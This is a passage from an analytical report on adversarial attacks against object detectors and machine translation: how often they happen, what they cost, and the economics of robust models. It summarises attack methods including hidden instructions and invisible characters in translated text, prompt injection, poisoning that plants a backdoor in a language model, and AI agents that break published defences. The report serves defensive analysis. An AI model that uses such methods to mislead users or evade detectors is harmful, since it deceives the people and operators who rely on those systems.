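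This is why an absence of reports is weak evidence. With the shares in the example, each attack has a 0.2% chance of entering the record (0.1 × 0.2 × 0.1). If 100 people had attacked detectors in the past year, there would be about an 82% chance (0.998¹⁰⁰) that the record contained none of the attacks, compared with 100% if nobody had. An empty record is nearly as likely in both cases, so it does little to distinguish them. If each attack instead had a 10% chance of entering the record, the chance that all 100 would be missing is less than 1 in 30,000, and an empty record would be strong evidence that they had not happened. Both calculations assume that each attack's chance of being recorded is independent of the others, which would not be true if one company kept all 100 attacks secret.

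### What would have to be logged

To estimate the rate of attacks, an operator would need to keep a random sample of all inputs, including those that raised no alert. For an object detector, the operator would need to save the original images, the boxes and scores, the software version and the threshold. The operator would also need independent evidence of what was there, such as a map of road signs, readings from a second sensor or a person's check of the images. For a translation system, the operator would need to save the translation, the model version and the source text exactly as the computer stored it, because a printed copy would lose any hidden characters.

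Reviewers would then have to separate attacks from accidents. The reporting scheme by Bieringer and colleagues covers much of what they would need, including the attacker's apparent intent and access, the defences in place and the resulting harm. When three of the researchers independently used it to describe the same five incidents, their answers overlapped by 71% on average. ChatGPT's overlap with human coders was only about 55%, so automating this step would add errors. The researchers also say that nobody yet knows how to monitor AI systems to catch the most attacks with limited resources.

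The sample would have to be large. If attacks make up a share q of all inputs and reviewers recognise a share s of the attacks they see, the chance of finding none in a random sample of size m is about e^(−s × q × m). This falls to 5% when s × q × m is about 3. An operator who finds no attacks can therefore say with 95% confidence that q is below

3 / (s × m)

With 100,000 inputs and reviewers who recognise half of all attacks, the limit is 6 in 100,000. Within that limit, a camera that processes 30 frames a second could still receive more than 150 attacked frames a day. Sampling whole visits or journeys would be more useful than sampling single frames, because one person in a patterned jumper can appear in hundreds of frames. If the reviewers can't recognise any attacks, s is zero and the formula gives no limit, however many inputs they check.

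The operator can estimate s by secretly adding known attacks to the sample and counting how many the reviewers find. Yuan and colleagues tested their search tool in a similar way, using altered pictures of their own. For printed patches, the operator would have to film people carrying them past the camera, and the estimate would apply only to patterns like those tested.

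## The skill, time and money an attack takes, and what attackers choose instead

Attacks on detectors and translators range from a sentence that anyone can type to a pattern that took a year of automated tests. The table compares eight kinds of attack, with the researchers' figures where they gave any.

| Attack | Access needed | Expertise | Equipment | Queries to the target | Time | Can the attacker tell that it worked? |
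|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patterns that hide a stop sign | The detector or a similar one | Machine learning | Computer, printer | None | Not reported | Only by driving the same model of car past it |
| Patches and clothing that hide people | The detector or a similar one | Machine learning | Computer, printer or fabric | None, or a median of 177 to 1,079 per picture without the internals | Not reported | No |
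| Altered spam and phishing images | An account or a website | None | Image editor | One per post or page | Probably minutes | Usually, from whether it stays up |
| Vehicle paint and number-plate rims | None for paint, a free plate reader for a rim | None for paint, some programming for a rim | Paint, or a camera and under $100 | None | A year for the wrapped Yaris | Rarely |
| Altered words or speech | The translator's internals or its output | Programming or machine learning | Computer | About 23 to 1,000 per sentence | Under 0.1 seconds to write 1,000 paraphrases | Yes, by running the translator |
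| Copied translators and hidden characters | The public service | Machine learning to copy, none for hidden characters | Specialised hardware to copy, a web browser for characters | Millions to copy, a few hundred per sentence to place characters well | 6,207 computer-hours to collect translations, 7 minutes per sentence for characters | Yes, by running the translator |
| False translations in training data | A website that crawlers visit | Some programming | Websites | None | Until the next training run | Only once the retrained model is out |
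| Instructions hidden in a text | The text itself | None | Any computer | A few tries | Probably minutes | Yes, by running the translator |

Spammers have some of the easiest conditions in the table, and their attacks are also the best-documented in real-world use. Ease alone can't explain this, because hiding an instruction or an invisible character in a text is just as easy, yet there is no documented case of anyone using either to mislead a user of machine translation. A spammer can earn money from every advertisement that gets through, while few people have an obvious way to profit from a mistranslation. The crews who painted Russian lorries got little feedback, but paint costs almost nothing compared with a lorry.

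### Inventing, rebuilding or reusing an attack

The skill, time and money needed also depend on whether the attacker invents a method, rebuilds a published one or reuses a finished pattern. Inventing a method usually takes specialists. Three research groups worked out how to hide a stop sign from a detector in a moving car, and one of them had earlier doubted that it was possible.

A competent programmer can rebuild a published attack. Wang's team rebuilt three road-sign attacks without the original code, and their versions worked about as well as the originals or better. Kalidasu and Ganapathy used established methods to design a new number-plate rim, and AI assistants wrote the code.

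Reusing an attack takes hardly any skill. Someone can print a pattern, copy a sentence or paste text into the website that adds hidden characters. But a finished pattern may not fit the target, as Wang's tests on cars showed. Hidden characters carry over between services more easily.

Sharing a pattern can make it cheap. Suppose a specialist spends $40,000 worth of time on a pattern and each print costs $50. A single user pays $40,050, but 1,000 users who split the cost pay $90 each. But a pattern that 1,000 people use is easier for the defender to find and add to the detector's training pictures.

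### When a more robust model pays for itself

Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2025) argue in *You Don’t Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* that most companies have no immediate need for a robust model, meaning one that attacks seldom fool. They estimate that training an ordinary model costs between $40 and $100,000, and a robust one can need 100 to more than 1,000 times as much computing. Robust models also tend to make more mistakes on ordinary inputs, because they ignore weak clues that are useful but easy to manipulate.

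Raff and colleagues compare the average cost of errors per prediction. In slightly different notation, A is the ordinary model's accuracy, z is the accuracy that the robust model gives up, and p is the share of inputs that are attacks. An error caused by an attack costs k times as much as an ordinary error. They assume that every attack fools the ordinary model and none fools the robust one, although the robust model still makes its usual errors on attacked inputs. If an ordinary error costs 1, the average costs are:

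ordinary model: (1 − p)(1 − A) + pk

robust model: (1 − p)(1 − A + z) + pk(1 − A + z)

The robust model is worth having if its cost is lower. To find the break-even point, set the two equal and subtract (1 − p)(1 − A) from both sides:

pk = (1 − p)z + pk(1 − A + z)

Moving the last term to the left gives pk(A − z) = (1 − p)z, and solving for z gives

z = pkA / (1 − p + pk)

If both kinds of error are equally harmful, k is 1 and this becomes z = pA. For a model with 95% accuracy and attacks making up 1% of inputs, the largest acceptable loss of accuracy is 0.95 percentage points, so the robust model must be at least 94.05% accurate. The next table gives the largest acceptable loss for other values, also at 95% accuracy.

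| Share of inputs that are attacks | Attack costs the same as an ordinary error | 100 times as much | 10,000 times as much |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.95 points | 47.7 points | 94.1 points |
| 0.01% | 0.0095 points | 0.94 points | 47.5 points |
| 0.0001% | 0.000095 points | 0.0095 points | 0.94 points |

Rare attacks can therefore justify a robust model if each one is expensive enough. Raff and colleagues give the example of a loan that software approves by mistake. An ordinary borrower may pay the money back, or a court may order them to, but a fraudster may already have moved it out of reach.

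Their general equation contains a misprint. With cₙ for the cost of an ordinary error and cₐ for the cost of an attack, it reads

p cₐ z + cₙ = p(cₐ A + cₙ z)

The second term should be cₙ z. As printed, the equation would give pA = 1 for equal costs, which is possible only if every input is an attack and the model is never wrong on ordinary inputs. The result for equal costs, z = pA, follows from the corrected equation, so the misprint doesn't affect the argument.

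Training costs raise the bar further. Let D be the extra cost of training the robust model, divided by the number of predictions it will make. If all errors cost the same amount c, the model pays for itself only if

c > D / (pA − z)

Raff and colleagues derive this from an equation that has a minus sign where there should be a plus, but the result is again correct. Suppose that robust training costs an extra $1 million and lowers accuracy by 0.5 points, and that 1% of inputs are attacks. Over 10 million predictions, D is 10 cents, and the robust model pays off if an error costs more than about $22. Over a billion predictions, that threshold falls to 22 cents. If z is larger than pA, the robust model isn't worthwhile however much an error costs.

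### How well the assumptions hold

Assuming perfect attacks and a perfect defence makes the robust model look better than it is. If an attack succeeds with probability s on the ordinary model and r on the robust one, the acceptable loss for equal costs is roughly pA(s − r). Raff and colleagues cite research in which attackers with imperfect knowledge of the target succeeded at most 33% of the time. If attacks succeeded 33% of the time on the ordinary model and 10% on the robust one, the acceptable loss in the first example would shrink from 0.95 points to about 0.22.

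No known defence is perfect. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate*, say that progress has been slow even on the "toy" problem of small changes to an input. More realistic values for s and r therefore strengthen the case against robust models.

The accuracy loss need not be large, though. PBCAT, the training method that helped detectors find people in adversarial clothing, lowered average precision on pictures without a patch by 0.8 points. Average precision differs from accuracy, but if accuracy also fell by 0.8 points, from 95%, and the defence were perfect, the method would be worth using if at least 1 input in 120 were an attack, leaving out training costs. If a successful attack did 100 times as much harm as an ordinary error, 1 in 12,000 would be enough.

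The hardest number to find is p, which neither surveys nor incident records provide. Raff and colleagues rate different attacks partly by judgement. They recommend carefully checking a random sample of predictions, which gives an upper limit for p. Suppose a company's reviewers would recognise half of all attacks, and they find none in 100,000 inputs. The true share could still be as high as 6 in 100,000. If an attack costs 100 times as much as an ordinary error, the acceptable loss at that share is 0.57 points, and finding no attacks can settle the question. If an attack costs 10,000 times as much, the acceptable loss is 36 points, and the question stays open.

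Missing a stop sign can cause a serious crash, but that doesn't make k large, because a miss in ordinary traffic can cause the same crash. k rises above 1 mainly if the attacker picks a place where a crash is more likely or would be worse. A robust detector that misses more unaltered signs could therefore cause more crashes than it prevents. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* similarly argues that a classifier that resists tiny changes but does worse on unaltered stop signs is not obviously an improvement.

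The share of attacks can also change in response to the defences. If companies fix their ordinary security problems but leave their models as they are, Raff and colleagues expect adversarial attacks to become the easiest way in eventually. They want companies to plan for robust models in the long term, and they make exceptions for three groups that should act sooner:

- governments and their suppliers, because hostile states can afford to try many methods at once
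- banks and other targets where a successful attack pays well
- companies whose models many customers build into their own products

They also favour robust models where attackers can reverse-engineer a product at home, as with antivirus software. By that reasoning, cars and security cameras are also worth examining, since an attacker can buy one and try to extract its object detector.

For everyone else, they suggest cheaper measures. A company can require a credit card or a security key before anyone can use its model, add hand-written rules, or retrain the model every few months so that old attacks stop working. Requiring a credit card wouldn't work for a street camera, but retraining its model could make a printed jumper ineffective. A car could have a rule to slow down wherever the map shows a stop sign, even if the camera doesn't detect one.

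### Eight cases described as real-world attacks

Raff and colleagues also reviewed eight well-known cases, most from MITRE's ATLAS collection. They left out cases that had no other detailed account or that relied on human effort alone, such as that of Microsoft's chatbot Tay. For each case they kept, they asked whether the attacker had a motive, whether an easier method existed, whether the attack took place only in academic research, and whether ordinary security measures would have helped.

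| Case | Problems they identified |
|---|---|
| Text added to malware so that the antivirus product Cylance accepts it | Outsiders reported it and the company responded |
| Wallace's copies of translation services | Academic test without malice, weak motive |
| Exposed code and data at a face recognition company | Outsiders reported it and the company responded |
| A printed sticker on a hat that defeats face recognition | Academic test, weak motive, easier method available |
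| A copied model used to evade Proofpoint's spam filter | Weak motive, outsiders reported it and the company responded |
| Stolen photos and deepfakes used against a Chinese tax office | Ordinary measures would have helped |
| Bing's alleged copying of Google's search results | None |
| A sound that fools speaker recognition | Academic test, weak motive, ordinary measures would have helped |

Seven of the eight cases have at least one problem, but only four fail because of a weak motive, an unrealistic setting or an easier alternative. The tax office fraud was a real attack, even if fingerprint checks might have prevented it, as Raff and colleagues say. The review is therefore better evidence that ordinary security measures work than that nobody carries out such attacks. The eight cases were also hand-picked, so they can't show how common either outcome is.

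Raff and colleagues see little reason to copy a translation service, which is debatable. They argue that it supports more than 100 languages, so a thief would have to repeat the process over 5,000 times to cover every pair. That is a good argument against copying the whole business, but Wallace's team used the copies to design attacks, and someone who wants to mislead German readers needs only one language pair.

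They also argue that a conspicuous sticker on a hat, or adversarial clothing, would draw attention to a person who wants to avoid it. This objection is strong when a guard is watching, but weaker when software searches thousands of hours of video and people look only at the scenes it flags.

Raff and colleagues' low rating for poisoning looks outdated, at least for text. They put its likelihood at about zero, as they had in a 2023 preprint, partly because an attacker who must alter a lot of data could use the effort better elsewhere. Souly's team has since planted a backdoor in language models with just 250 documents. Raff and colleagues propose digital signatures to detect changes to an example or its label, though they acknowledge that an attacker could still poison the original source. A signature can show that a sentence pair hasn't changed since the developer collected it, but not that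 the translation was correct.

### Why attackers choose simpler methods

Often a simpler method achieves the same goal. Someone who has broken into a hospital's computers could alter a scan so that a model misses a tumour, but Raff and colleagues point out that changing the patient's record is much easier. Malware authors can buy "packing" tools that disguise a program's contents, so they don't need to study the detector's model. *Motivating the Rules of the Game* suggests that an attacker could knock over a stop sign or cover it with a picture of another sign.

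An attacker also has no reason to make a change subtle if the audience doesn't mind seeing it. People who illegally stream boxing matches get past copyright filters by cropping the picture or filming a television screen, and their viewers put up with it because they want to see the fight. In 2018, *Motivating the Rules of the Game* found no convincing example of a real product that an attacker could fool only with an imperceptible change.

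Limited access is another reason. Network intrusion detection software isn't designed for outsiders to query, so an intruder gets little of the feedback needed to search for changes that evade it. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* calls "blind" changes the most practical attacks on such software because they require neither queries nor knowledge of the model. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) describes an intermediate method, in which the attacker tries many random changes and keeps the best one, which requires less knowledge than computing a gradient.

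Attackers may find it easier to exploit ordinary security weaknesses than to mount an adversarial attack. Anderson (2021), in *The Practical Divide between Adversarial ML Research and Security Practice*, drew on an exercise in which Microsoft staff attacked the company's own machine-learning systems. He concluded that access controls and permissions were still the most important protection. An intruder who gets past them may be able to read the training data, steal the model or change its output directly.

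Optimised attacks become more attractive when simple methods carry a penalty or no longer work. Covering a number plate is illegal and easy for a police officer to spot, so a driver might prefer a rim that looks like decoration. *Motivating the Rules of the Game* gives the example of guards at an entrance who don't know the faces of the people they are meant to keep out. They would stop anyone in a mask, so a banned person needs a disguise that fools the camera without looking suspicious. Similarly, if filters start catching blurred and rotated advertisements, spammers have more reason to try computed noise.

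### Does AI lower the skill needed?

Language models can already do some of the specialist's work. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested whether language models could break published defences for image classifiers without help. It contains 51 versions of defences from research papers and 24 simpler ones from a course for students. For each defence, the model receives the code and 1,000 images and has to alter the images without changing any pixel by more than a fixed limit, typically 8 of the 255 brightness steps. A defence counts as broken if its accuracy falls below half the original value.

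The researchers split the job into four steps:

1. The model gets the defence's code to run on an image.
2. It rewrites the code so that it can compute a gradient.
3. It tries the fast gradient sign method.
4. It extends this to an attack with many small steps.

Carlini and colleagues published the final version in July 2025. The table combines scores from that version with the Claude 3.7 Sonnet scores from the March version.

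| Attacker | Research defences broken | Student exercises broken |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 13% | 75% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 21% | 54% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 30% | 79% |
| Best combination of agents | 37% | 87% |

Many of the attempts failed because of programming problems rather than the attack itself. Claude 3.7 Sonnet got 31 of the 51 research defences to run, computed gradients for 22 and broke 11. No model broke any of the 16 defences written for an old version of the TensorFlow software, because the models kept calling functions that version doesn't have.

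Models from 2026 are much better at programming but appear to have no published scores, so the 2025 results probably understate what an attacker could do now. In 2025, each attempt to break a defence cost between $0.51 and $3.74, depending on the model. At $0.51 an attempt and a 13% success rate, each broken defence cost about $4.

AI agents have also devised new white-box algorithms for attacking language models, which outperformed more than 30 existing algorithms in *Claudini* (2026). Against one safety model, the new algorithms succeeded up to 80% of the time, compared with at most 50% for the older ones. Some also worked for prompt injection against a model the agents had not used to develop them, which makes the result relevant to translation systems built on language models.

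These tests cover expertise but not the other obstacles to an attack. The agents had the target's code or internals, and a computer could score every attempt. Someone who wants to hide from a street camera has neither that access nor automatic scoring, and AI can't tell them which detector the camera runs. An assistant can write the code for a printed pattern, but a person still has to print it and test it outdoors. For spam, text and online translation, an agent could repeatedly change an input, submit it and check the result itself.

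Criminals already use such agents in cyberattacks generally. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports on a November post in which the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) said it had seen a rise in these attacks since September. The attackers used automated tools originally meant for testing an organisation's own defences, together with cheap open models or illegally resold access to commercial ones. These tools work faster than people, search more thoroughly and cost little to run, but they are easy to detect because they generate a lot of activity.

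The NCSC's account is about break-ins to computer systems, and Martin mentions no attacks on object detectors or translators. The agency said the weaknesses were not new and that good security practice could prevent nearly everything it had seen. The NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) likewise expects AI to make attackers faster and more efficient but not to change their goals.

Easier break-ins could either encourage or discourage attacks on object detectors and translation models. An intruder who steals a model's files can design a white-box attack on it, which removes one of the main obstacles in the table. But if AI also makes it easier to steal a password or alter a database, attackers have less reason to attack the model.
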